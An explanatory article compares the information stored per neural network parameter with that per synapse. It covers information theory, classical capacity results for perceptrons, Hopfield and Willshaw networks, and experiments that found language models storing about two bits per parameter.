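# How much information a neural network parameter stores, compared with a synapse

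## What it means for a parameter or a synapse to store information

Artificial neural networks and brains both store much of what they learn in the strengths of their connections. Each strength in an artificial network is a number called a parameter, while the connections in a brain are synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, although each parameter was a 16-bit number. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories, and estimated that each could store about 4.7 bits.

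The figures of 16, 2 and 4.7 bits measure different things, and explaining how they differ requires a few definitions.

### Parameters and synapses

A parameter is one adjustable number in an artificial network. Most parameters are weights, which scale the connections between artificial neurons. The network multiplies the signal from one neuron by a weight before adding it to the input of the next. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a trained model as a specific configuration of billions of such values. Training usually starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors on its training data. Afterwards the values normally stay fixed, and anyone who has the model file can read each of them exactly.

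A synapse is a contact through which one neuron influences another, and experience can change its strength. The sending neuron's output fibre is called the axon, and the receiving neuron's branches are called dendrites. Many synapses sit on a dendritic spine, a small bulb (the head) joined to the dendrite by a thin neck. When an electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon, the synapse may release a chemical that acts on the receiving neuron. Weak synapses fail to release it more often than strong ones.

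A synapse's strength can't be read from a file as a parameter's value can, so anatomists use the volume of the spine head as a proxy. Bartol and colleagues cite earlier work in which spine size correlates with the number of receptors on the spine, the probability of neurotransmitter release and the measured effect of the synapse. The proxy is good, but a figure in bits for spine size measures memory only indirectly, through anatomy.

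### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The bit comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which credits the word to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. N such devices have 2^N joint states and can store N bits, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. A digit wheel on a mechanical calculator has ten positions, so it can store log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

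That rule treats every state as equally likely. Where some outcomes are likelier than others, Shannon used a quantity called entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone learns it:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because its outcome is easy to predict. For n equally likely outcomes, the formula reduces to log₂ n. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, gave each invented person a birth date drawn at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. That makes 67,200 possible dates and an entropy of about 16 bits. A 16-bit parameter has almost enough states to label them all, but a network that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about eight parameters to store one date.

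Mutual information is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Shannon illustrated the subtraction with a noisy telegraph line that carries 1,000 random binary digits per second and flips 1 in 100 of them. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line transmits 919 bits per second. Subtracting only the flipped digits would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits per second for a line whose output had nothing to do with its input, because half the digits would still match by chance, even though such a line transmits no information.

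The same formula applies to memory if X is the past data and Y is what a reader can later retrieve from the system. The mutual information is then how much information about the data the system has preserved for that reader.

### Three quantities called bits per connection

**Bit-width** is the number of binary digits that engineers choose for holding a parameter in memory or arithmetic. *Rewriting TTS Inference Economics* (2026) traces the usual choice for language models from 32 bits down to 16 and, more recently, 8. Reducing the bit-width of an existing network is called quantization. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a model with about 8 billion parameters that takes up 16.6 gibibytes on disk at 16 bits, or roughly two bytes per parameter. Theorists sometimes use the term bit complexity instead, as in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of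 Transformers* (2024), and multiply it by the number of parameters to get the size of the whole model. A synapse has no bit-width because nobody assigned it a fixed number of digits.

**Distinguishable levels** are the values of a noisy quantity that an observer can tell apart by a stated criterion. The base-2 logarithm of their number gives a figure in bits. The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from 26 distinguishable sizes.

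**Recoverable information** is information about past data that someone can read from a system's outputs. A network's capacity is the most recoverable information that experiments or proofs show a network of its size can hold. Bits per parameter is that capacity divided by the number of parameters. In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits of knowledge stores 2.2 bits per parameter.

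A dial shows how the three can differ. Suppose it has 16 marks in a circle, and one person sets the pointer and another reads it later. Labelling each mark takes four binary digits, so the bit-width is 4.

Now suppose the pointer is loose, so that when the reader looks, it is equally likely to be where the setter left it or one mark further clockwise. If the setter uses only every second mark, the reader can always work out the original position. That leaves 8 distinguishable levels, or 3 bits. A teaching page from UMSL (the University of Missouri–St. Louis) describes a larger version of this problem, a defective typewriter in which each of 26 keys prints either its own letter or the next one, so only 13 keys can be used without ambiguity. More noise leaves fewer levels. In a 27-key version in *Noisy channel coding* (Murray, 2010), each key may also print the letter before it, which leaves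 only 9 usable keys, or about 3.2 bits.

The count also depends on how much error the reader will accept. Someone who needs to read the dial correctly only half the time could count all 16 marks as separate levels and report 4 bits for the same loose pointer.

Both calculations leave out what the dial is for. Suppose the setter wants to record which of four equally likely events took place, and assigns each event one quarter of the dial. The setter always gets the pointer into the right quarter but leaves it on a random mark within that quarter. A reader who knows which quarter stands for which event can still tell which event took place, and so recovers two bits of information about it.

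- The event has an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
- Three of the four marks in each quarter identify the event with certainty, because a pointer found there must have started in the same quarter even if it slipped.
- The mark at the start of each quarter is ambiguous. The pointer may have been set there, or it may have slipped from the end of the previous quarter, and the two are equally likely. The reader is left with 1 bit of uncertainty.
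- The pointer shows such a mark a quarter of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits.

The recoverable information is therefore 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 bits. The dial itself hasn't changed, but much of the variation in pointer position now reflects the setter's clumsiness rather than the event. A careful setter with eight possible events to record could have used every second mark and stored 3 bits.

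| Quantity | The dial | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width | 4 bits | 16 bits per parameter, a common storage format |
| Logarithm of distinguishable levels | 3 bits | 4.7 bits per synapse (Bartol and colleagues) |
| Recoverable information | 1.75 bits | 2 bits per parameter (Allen-Zhu and Li) |

The training procedure sets a neural network's parameters. A low measurement of recoverable information may therefore be due to the network's limited capacity, the way it was trained, or training data that contained too little information to fill that capacity.

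In the brain, it is harder to recover all the information that a synapse's levels could represent, because other neurons cannot measure a spine's size directly. Bartol and colleagues point out that a single incoming spike is not enough to read out a synapse's strength. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction theoretically in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*. Counting a synapse's possible states gives an upper bound, which an ideal observer with direct access to the synapse could reach. Their paper focuses on how much a network can store and then retrieve through its own signals, such as spikes, which can be much less.

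Recoverable information is hard to measure because a correct output does not prove that the model stored the answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" It may have memorized the answer, or it may be able to multiply. They define a model's total memorization as the mutual information between the dataset and the trained model, then separate the part specific to the dataset from the part that reflects general patterns. They estimate memorization by measuring how much shorter a description of the data becomes when the model is used to help encode it. Random data make the separation easy because they contain no general patterns to learn.

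### Why recoverable information cannot exceed bit-width

Suppose someone uses the dial's 16 marks to record which of 32 equally likely events happened. The reader makes one guess for each mark, so they can identify at most 16 of the events correctly. They will be wrong at least half the time, even with a perfectly tight pointer and the best possible code.

The mutual information between some data and a memory cannot exceed the memory's entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of its number of states. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(Pb) states, so it can hold at most Pb bits about its training data, or b bits per parameter. Reading the network through its outputs can lose information but cannot add any. Morris and colleagues state the entropy limit as a formal proposition, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model with 8-bit parameters cannot exceed 8 bits of knowledge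 per parameter. A count of distinguishable levels gives no such guarantee about how much information can be recovered, because the count depends on the criterion used to tell levels apart.

The limit holds only on average, both across the network's parameters and across the datasets it might have had to learn. The limit applies to the network's total, so some parameters may contribute a great deal and others nothing. If the setter and the reader of a dial agree in advance that mark 7 stands for a particular novel, the reader can recover the whole novel from a pointer on mark 7, but the text comes from their agreement, not the dial. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly point out that a designer could write one fixed dataset into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. A fair test must therefore draw the data at random, independently of the design.

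### Why the choice matters

People often compare brains with machines by multiplying the number of connections by the precision of each one. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, did this calculation for the mammalian cortex. They estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, took an average density of 500 billion synapses per cubic centimetre, and concluded that the cortex can hold about 1 to 1.5 trillion bits per cubic centimetre.

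Any error in the precision carries through to the total, and it can reverse a comparison of one parameter with one synapse. At 16 bits per parameter and 4.7 bits per synapse, the parameter appears to hold more than three times as much as the synapse. At 2 bits per parameter, the synapse appears to hold more than twice as much. Neither comparison is sound as it stands, because both mix two kinds of quantity.

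Multiplying the number of synapses by the precision of each can also give a misleading estimate of the information they store. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) analysed a model memory built from two-state synapses and found that, when there were many synapses, the information stored grew only with the square root of their number. Four times as many synapses therefore stored only twice as much information, not four times as much.

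The same arithmetic can be used to estimate a model's size from the facts it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which studies such estimates, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for the conversion. A given quantity of stored facts could therefore come from one model or from another twice its size.

### Storage and computation

All the figures so far are for storage, which is an amount measured in bits. Computation is a rate, usually given in operations per second, and a system can store a lot of information while doing little computation, or the reverse. A synapse that receives 25 spikes per second does 25 times as much signalling as one that receives one spike per second, but the strength it stores isn't necessarily more precise.

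Mixture-of-experts language models separate storage from computation by sending each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models listed in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, has 284 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active at a time. All 284 billion take up storage, while the arithmetic for each piece of text depends mainly on the 13 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models with 32 sub-networks had only about 1.3 times lower storage capacity than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, even though they used just 8.8% of their parameters when producing an output.

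Bit-width affects both memory use and arithmetic speed, which makes the two easy to confuse. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly released language models, compares three versions of one model that all store their weights at 4 bits and differ only in the precision of the activations, the temporary signals that pass through the network as it runs. All three save the same amount of memory. Only the version with 4-bit activations can also use faster 4-bit arithmetic, because the chips need both numbers in a multiplication to be 4 bits. The developers accepted a loss of 0.74 points in test scores to get that speed.

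## Mathematical limits on what one connection can hold

A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits on average, but many networks cannot use that much. Theorists have calculated how much information each connection can hold in simple models of memory, and their answers range from about a tenth of a bit to a number that grows without limit. The amount depends on the task, the learning rule and what the rest of the network can do with a connection's value.

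### Why a perceptron holds two bits per weight

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of m input patterns should be labeled +1 or −1. Each label then carries one bit that can't be predicted from the pattern, so a perceptron that labels every pattern correctly has stored m bits.

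Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how large m can be. For example, if a perceptron has two weights, they can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each pattern corresponds to a straight line through the origin, which separates the weights that label the pattern +1 from those that label it −1. Four patterns give four lines, which cut the plane into eight sectors. All the weights within a sector produce the same four labels, so the perceptron can produce only 8 of the 16 possible labelings.

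For more weights, Cover counted the regions by adding one pattern at a time. Write C(m, n) for the number of labelings that n weights can produce for m patterns. The boundary of a new pattern has one dimension fewer than the full space of weights, so the m older boundaries cut it into C(m, n − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, which gives

C(m + 1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n − 1)

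A single pattern can have either label, so C(1, n) = 2. Starting from there, the rule leads to

C(m, n) = 2 × [(m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose n−1)]

Dividing this number by the 2^m possible labelings gives the chance of getting at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When m = 2n, there are 2n − 1 tosses, and getting at most n − 1 heads is as likely as getting at most n − 1 tails. Exactly one of these must happen, so each has a chance of one half.

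The share of possible labelings that a large perceptron can reproduce falls sharply around two patterns per weight. For 100 weights, an approximation in the teaching note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a share of 99.9% at 160 patterns and 0.5% at 240. Cover therefore put the capacity at two patterns per weight, or 2 bits per weight for random binary labels.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure by a different route in the late 1980s, as Krauth and Mézard recount in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (1989). Gardner calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings would store a given number of random patterns, and found that it falls to zero at two patterns per weight. The settings that work form a single convex region, not separate regions where a search could get stuck. Good algorithms can therefore reach the limit, according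 to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989).

The result rests on several assumptions. The patterns must be varied enough that, in any set of n, none is a weighted sum of the others. The perceptron has to store only the labels, because it receives each pattern as input. Its weights can have unlimited precision. A label counts as correct however narrowly the sum falls on the right side of zero, so a perceptron at full capacity has no tolerance for noise. Requiring the sum to be at least some minimum distance from zero lowers the capacity.

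The figure also applies only when the labels are chosen independently of the weights. For n weights and ten patterns per weight, Cover's formula still allows about 2^(4.7n) labelings, so testing every pattern could distinguish that many weight settings, or about 4.7 bits per weight. But those labelings are a tiny share of the 2^(10n) possible ones, so the weights can almost never reproduce a random set of labels.

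Allen-Zhu and Li's language models also stored about 2 bits per parameter, but Cover's theorem does not predict this result. Their networks had many layers and 16-bit parameters, and had to produce names and dates rather than single labels. Cover's proof applies to curved boundaries such as spheres if the boundary's formula is linear in its parameters. In a network with several layers, the parameters multiply one another, so the formula is not linear in them and the proof does not apply.

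### Weights with only two values

Krauth and Mézard asked how much a perceptron can store if every weight must be either +1 or −1. A perceptron with n such weights has 2^n settings, so it can hold at most 1 bit per weight. Each random label rules out about half of the remaining settings, so after n labels an average of one is left. But most sets of n patterns leave no settings, and a few leave many, which raises the average. Using a method from statistical physics, Krauth and Mézard predicted that above about 0.83 labels per weight, there is typically no setting that fits all the labels.

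They also gave a rough argument for a similar figure. Gardner's calculation gives the fraction of real-valued settings that work for a given number of patterns. If the 2^n binary settings of n weights are scattered evenly among the real-valued ones, about one of them should still work when that fraction falls to 1 in 2^n. This happens at 0.85 patterns per weight. A simpler version of the physicists' method had given 1.27, which is impossible for two-valued weights.

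The capacity for binary weights took more than three decades to prove. Mathematicians had solved the problem for real-valued weights by using the convexity of the solutions, but *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) notes that this convexity is absent with binary weights, and that even improving on the simple upper limit of 1 was hard. Ding and Sun established a lower limit of 0.83 in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018); physicists use "Ising" to mean two-valued. Huang proved the matching upper limit in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024). Both results depended on numerical conditions, which *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verified by computer. The constant begins 0.83307860.

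A network may be unable to learn suitable weights even when they are proven to exist. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that algorithms whose output changes little when their input changes slightly cannot reliably find a solution that has no others nearby. A training procedure may therefore fall short of 0.83 unless it can find solutions that lie close together.

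A perceptron can store 0.83 bits per weight when each weight is a single binary digit and 2 bits per weight when weights have unlimited precision, an increase by a factor of only 2.4. Precision beyond the first few digits adds almost nothing to this capacity.

### Networks that recall whole patterns

A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections among n neurons, each of which is either on or off, and can recall a complete pattern from a damaged copy. It learns by Hebb's rule, which, for each pattern, raises the strength of the connection between two neurons by one step if they are in the same state and lowers it by one step if they are not. Krauth and Mézard cite a capacity of about 0.14n patterns, each n bits long, with a small fraction of wrong bits in each recalled pattern. Divided among n² connections, that is about 0.14 bits per connection. Hebb's rule gives the connection from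 A to B the same strength as the one from B to A, so counting each pair once gives about 0.28 bits per connection for the same network.

A Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons at this limit has stored 140 patterns, and each connection is the sum of 140 steps up or down. Each connection can therefore take 141 values, enough to encode just over 7 bits, but it holds only 0.14 bits of recoverable information. Keeping only the sign of each connection reduces this to about 0.1 bits. The learning rule wastes most of the remaining capacity because it adds every pattern in the same way, regardless of how the patterns interfere with one another. With the best possible weights, which can differ between the two directions of a connection, the same neurons would reach Gardner's limit of 2 bits per connection.

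*Online Memorization of Random Firing Sequences by a Recurrent Neural Network* (Murer and Loeliger, 2020) compares two learning rules in a network that memorizes a sequence of firing patterns. With a single pass through the sequence, the guaranteed capacity per connection fell towards zero bits in proportion to 1/ln n as the number of neurons, n, grew. With repeated passes that each corrected some of the remaining error, the network could hold at least 1 bit per connection if its neurons fired half the time.

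A Willshaw network has synapses that are either on or off, and all of them start off. To link an input pattern to an output pattern, it switches on every synapse between the k active input neurons and the k active output neurons. It never switches one off again. During recall, an output neuron fires only if all k of its synapses from the active inputs are on. The limit for this network is ln 2, or about 0.69 bits per synapse. For n input and n output neurons, the derivation takes a few steps:

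1. Each association switches on k² of the n² synapses, some of which are already on. After m associations a fraction f is on, where ln(1/(1−f)) ≈ mk²/n².
2. An output neuron that should stay silent fires by mistake if all k of the relevant synapses happen to be on, which has probability f^k. Allowing about one such mistake per recalled pattern means that n × f^k = 1, so k = log₂ n / log₂(1/f).
3. In a very large network, it takes about k log₂ n bits to specify which k of the n neurons are active, so the m output patterns contain about mk log₂ n bits.
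4. Dividing by n² synapses and substituting from the earlier steps gives ln(1/(1−f)) × log₂(1/f) bits per synapse.

A Willshaw network can store at most ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per synapse, when half its synapses are on. According to Knoblauch and colleagues, reaching this limit requires a large network, very sparse patterns and a cue without errors. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* gives a lower maximum, about 0.11 bits per synapse, when the network has to recognize whether a pattern is old or new.

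| Model | Connection strengths | Task | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Any real number | Random labels without error | 2 |
| Binary perceptron | +1 or −1 | Random labels without error | 0.83 |
| Hopfield network | Sums of equal steps | Recall of whole patterns with few errors | 0.14 |
| Hopfield network, signs only | +1 or −1 | Recall of whole patterns with few errors | 0.1 |
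| Willshaw network | On or off | Recall of sparse patterns from a perfect cue | 0.69 |
| Willshaw network | On or off | Recognition of old patterns | 0.11 |

Four of the six rows describe connections with just two possible strengths, yet their capacities differ by a factor of eight.

### Synapses that keep learning

The models in the table learn a fixed set of patterns and then stop, but an animal keeps learning. If its synapses have a limited range of strengths, new memories must gradually overwrite old ones. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum analysed this situation for a single neuron with n synapses. Each synapse has W evenly spaced strengths, and each new pattern moves it up or down with some probability. They looked for the probabilities that would store the most information. The neuron is tested on whether the sum of its weighted inputs distinguishes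 patterns it has learned from new ones. Each pattern can contribute at most one bit, and the most recent patterns contribute the most.

When the neuron has few synapses, the information per synapse hardly depends on the number of strengths. It is about 0.11 bits for patterns in which half the inputs are active, and synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths store no more. The best two-state synapses copy the latest pattern and lose the one before. When the neuron has many synapses, the information per synapse rises in proportion to the number of strengths before levelling off, but falls with the square root of the number of synapses.

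The dividing line depends on how sparse the patterns are. For two-state synapses and patterns with 0.5% of inputs active, it is about 10,000 synapses, roughly the number on a neuron in the hippocampus.

When synapses are few, extra strengths add little information because memories that last longer are also fainter. Suppose each pattern moves each synapse by one step. If the number of strengths, W, doubles, each step becomes smaller compared with the whole range, and the signal from a new pattern is a quarter as strong relative to the noise from other patterns. A synapse also takes four times as long to drift across its range, so the pattern's trace lasts four times as long. For faint traces, the stored information is proportional to the signal's relative strength times the trace's duration, so the two changes cancel.

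A synapse could therefore have the 26 distinguishable sizes that Bartol and colleagues reported and still provide far less than 4.7 bits of recoverable information. In this model, each synapse's strength combines the effects of many patterns, and the neuron responds only to a total over all its active synapses. Finer levels record that mixture in more detail, but nothing downstream can separate it again from the total alone.

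The 0.11-bit figure isn't an estimate for real synapses. When Barrett and van Rossum had the neuron assign patterns to a high or low output, which is closer to the perceptron's task, it stored about twice as much for dense patterns and four times as much for sparse ones. Their numerical search covered at most eight synaptic strengths. They also note that a neuron may process the inputs to different dendrites separately, in which case each dendrite would count as a small neuron.

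### Information in which connections exist

The limits above assume that each connection has a fixed place and only its strength can change. Brains also grow and remove synapses, and a synapse's location can carry information even if all synapses are equally strong. According to Knoblauch and colleagues, this information is at most the logarithm of the number of places where the synapse could grow. A choice among 100,000 neighbouring neurons could represent 16.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for ten distinguishable strengths.

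Pruning shows how a synapse's location comes to hold information. Knoblauch and colleagues describe a small, fully connected Willshaw network with 49 synapses, of which 28 are on after learning. Removing the other 21 leaves the network's answers unchanged. It stores the same amount in fewer synapses, so the information per synapse rises by 75%.

The gain is larger when learning switches on fewer synapses. Dividing the Willshaw formula above by f gives the information per surviving synapse, which rises from 1.4 bits when half the synapses survive to 6.7 bits when 1% do. The network stores less in total, however, because the information per possible location falls from 0.69 to 0.07 bits over the same range. Both trends continue as f shrinks further. Wiring is therefore efficient when the limit is the number of synapses rather than the number of possible locations.

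An adult brain cannot grow every possible synapse and then prune the unused ones, so Knoblauch and colleagues' model keeps the number of synapses constant. Unused synapses disappear, new ones grow at random places, and those that land where they are needed to store a memory become permanent. For this to work, the brain has to replay the memory many times, and a synapse can grow only where an axon passes close to a dendrite. Under these assumptions, the researchers argue, the information in synaptic strengths may be negligible compared with that in the wiring. Measurements of spine size cannot test this claim because they cover only existing synapses, not the places where one could have grown.

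Training an ordinary language model can't store information in the choice of which neurons to connect, because the designers fix all the connections beforehand and only the values change. Where training can also choose the connections, the limit of b bits per b-bit parameter is too low. In one proof in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) account for this by counting b bits for each connection's value, plus up to 2 log₂ u bits to identify the two neurons it joins in a network of u neurons.

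### Packing many items into a few parameters

Vardi and colleagues also showed how to build a network that memorizes m labelled items with about √m parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the network would need about a thousand parameters to memorize a million items, compared with half a million for a perceptron.

The network works like a filing system:

1. The first layers convert each item into a single number, at some distance from the numbers of all the other items.
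2. The designer sorts the items by these numbers and divides them into about √m groups of about √m items. For each group, one parameter holds all the labels as consecutive digits of a long number, and another holds the items' own numbers in the same order.
3. When an item comes in, the network selects the two long numbers for its group. Later layers strip off their digits a block at a time. When a block matches the item, the network outputs the label from the same position.

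For example, if the labels in a group are 4, 0 and 7, a single parameter can store them as 407, and the network can extract the middle digit to get the second label.

Kajitsuka and Sato extended the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in a text. They proved that a single attention layer, used only to take an average, can give each input sequence a unique number. About √m parameters are then enough for memorization, and no transformer of this kind can memorize with substantially fewer.

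Using fewer parameters doesn't reduce the total information a network must store. There are 2^m ways to assign binary labels to m items, so a network that can store any of them needs at least m bits. If it has only √m parameters, each must hold about √m bits. For a million items, that is roughly a thousand bits per parameter, compared with the usual 16. Vardi and colleagues proved that networks of this kind need parameters this long. Using b-bit parameters reduces the number required by a factor of about b until b reaches √m, after which adding more bits doesn't reduce the number further.

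Mathematics sets no universal limit on how many bits a parameter can store. If a network's wiring and bit-width are fixed, each parameter can store at most as many bits as its bit-width, but this capacity can grow with the amount of data if the bit-width does too.

A perceptron with equally precise weights is still limited to 2 bits per weight because it can only add up weighted inputs. A digit far after the decimal point in one of its weights changes each sum only slightly, and the perceptron cannot read that digit separately. A deep network can read it because successive layers can magnify the number and remove its leading digits. This is why Vardi and colleagues' network has to become deeper as the number of items grows.

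The method requires a minimum distance between items. Without it, some sets of m items need at least (m − 1)/2 parameters. The proofs also rely on a designer who calculates the long numbers in advance. Vardi and colleagues left open whether ordinary training could find these numbers.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) compared the theory with trained networks by searching for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorize each dataset of up to 49,920 random facts. The number of parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers grew even more slowly than √m. However, the model also needed a table with a row of parameters for each person or thing in the facts, and for the largest dataset this table made up 99% of all parameters. When all parameters are counted, the models for the six largest datasets stored between 2.04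 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off.

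## Networks trained on invented facts: about two bits per parameter

Ordinary text is a poor test of how many bits a network can store, because nobody knows how much information the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented facts, drawing them at random from lists of known length so that they could calculate how many bits there were to learn. They then measured how many of those bits networks of different sizes had learned.

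### Biographies with a known information content

Each fact has a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birth date, October 2, 1996). In the main dataset, a program picks each person's name from 160 million possible names and chooses the other details independently:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
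| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

The program then writes the facts out in English. It has 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the order of the sentences, so a network can train on a thousand paragraphs about the same person without any of them repeating. The networks start from random parameters and train only on these biographies.

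The program chooses every detail independently, so a network can't work out one fact from another and must recall each one to answer correctly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives this as a reason for using a similar dataset.

Random facts also set a minimum size for the network, because it can't hold more bits than its parameters occupy. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) applies this limit to a table that assigns one of V values to each of K names. A network with W parameters of b bits each can store any such table only if

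bW ≥ K log₂ V

Storing one of 263 employers for each of 10 million people takes about 80 million bits, or at least 5 million 16-bit parameters.

### From prediction errors to stored bits

That calculation assumes perfect recall, but a trained network may predict one birth date with fairly high confidence and another only somewhat better than chance. Allen-Zhu and Li extended the argument to partial knowledge using the network's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error. A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. If it gives the correct one a probability p, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits.

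A network with no information about a person's birth date would do best to give all 67,200 possible dates the same probability, for a loss of 16.04 bits. If training raises the probability of the correct date to one half, the loss falls to 1 bit, and the network has stored the difference, 15.04 bits. A network that gives nearly all the probability to a wrong date can score below zero.

The researchers added up the loss only over the words that state a fact. They ignored how well the network predicted phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which contain no information about a particular person. The average loss that developers usually report covers every word, so it would have combined the loss on facts with the loss on these phrases.

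Names need a different calculation, because even a perfect network can't predict whose biography will come next. If the dataset contains N people, the network can at best give each of their names a probability of 1/N, which leaves a loss of log₂ N bits. But it can learn which of the N₀ possible names are in use, which reduces the loss by log₂ N₀ − log₂ N bits per person.

Dividing the total by the number of parameters, P, gives what Allen-Zhu and Li call the capacity ratio:

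R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − value loss)] / P

Here S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, so log₂ S₀ is 47.6, and the losses are averages per person in bits. The numerator is a lower bound on the information in the parameters, because a network with fewer possible settings could not achieve such low losses on average across random datasets.

For 10 million people, the calculation goes as follows:

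1. Each person's details contain 47.6 bits.
2. One in 16 possible names is in use, so each name adds log₂ 16, or 4 bits. (An exact count of the possible sets of names gives about 5.4 bits, so the formula is slightly too low here.)
3. The dataset therefore contains 10 million × 51.6, or 516 million bits.
4. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes 258 million parameters.

The network that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on this dataset had 20 layers and, by their counting method, about 255 million parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters occupy about 4.1 billion bits, eight times as many as the facts contain. Training took 8.5 days on 64 specialized chips.

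### A ceiling just above two bits

The main experiments used networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters and datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. Training included 1,000 exposures to each fact, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording.

A network much too large for its dataset has a low capacity ratio because there isn't enough to learn. With a billion parameters, the ratio could not exceed about 0.5 on the 516 million bits in the example. A network that is too small can't learn everything. The ratio indicates capacity between these extremes, where it always reached at least 2, and no network exceeded 2.3. Networks that needed to store 1.8 bits per parameter or less learned almost all the facts, so the shortfall in smaller networks was not simply a failure to learn this kind of text.

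The result barely changed when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the facts. In one set of experiments, they replaced the biographies with random strings, giving each person between 1 and 50 attributes and drawing each part of a value from a list of 10 to 10,000 possibilities. The peak was again at least 2 bits per parameter. It was slightly lower when the language model LLaMA2 wrote 40 versions of each biography, because LLaMA2 added irrelevant details.

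The design of the network also mattered little. GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral, three widely used designs, stored a similar maximum number of bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. A version of GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers had a similar maximum. Many researchers regard those layers as the main place where transformers store facts, but attention layers can evidently store them too. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity.

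This consistency makes 2 bits a good rule of thumb for facts of this kind, but the ceiling of 2.3 depends on the network, the task and the training method. Hand-built networks can store far more in each parameter, and Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits when they trained networks on random sequences.

The researchers also tested whether the networks could answer questions about the facts they had stored. They trained each network further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and then tested it on questions about the other half. The networks answered almost as accurately as they had completed the original biographies. Only networks at the limit of their capacity did worse, with accuracy lower by a factor of about 1.2.

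When the training text gave each person only one biography, always worded the same way, networks still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. They could reproduce the facts when prompted with the opening of a biography, but they could answer almost no direct questions about the people. The amount of information someone can recover from a network therefore depends on how they prompt it.

### Why repetition matters

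With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and differences between designs appeared. GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, and removing its feed-forward layers cut its storage by a factor of more than 1.5. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the lower storage of LLaMA and Mistral to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. All these networks could hold about 2 bits per parameter with enough training, so the shorter test mainly measured how fast they learned.

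One pass through the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. A large collection of web pages may give the capital of the United States a million times, but the birthplace of a minor official only once. A large model can therefore get more than enough exposures to common facts and far too few to rare ones.

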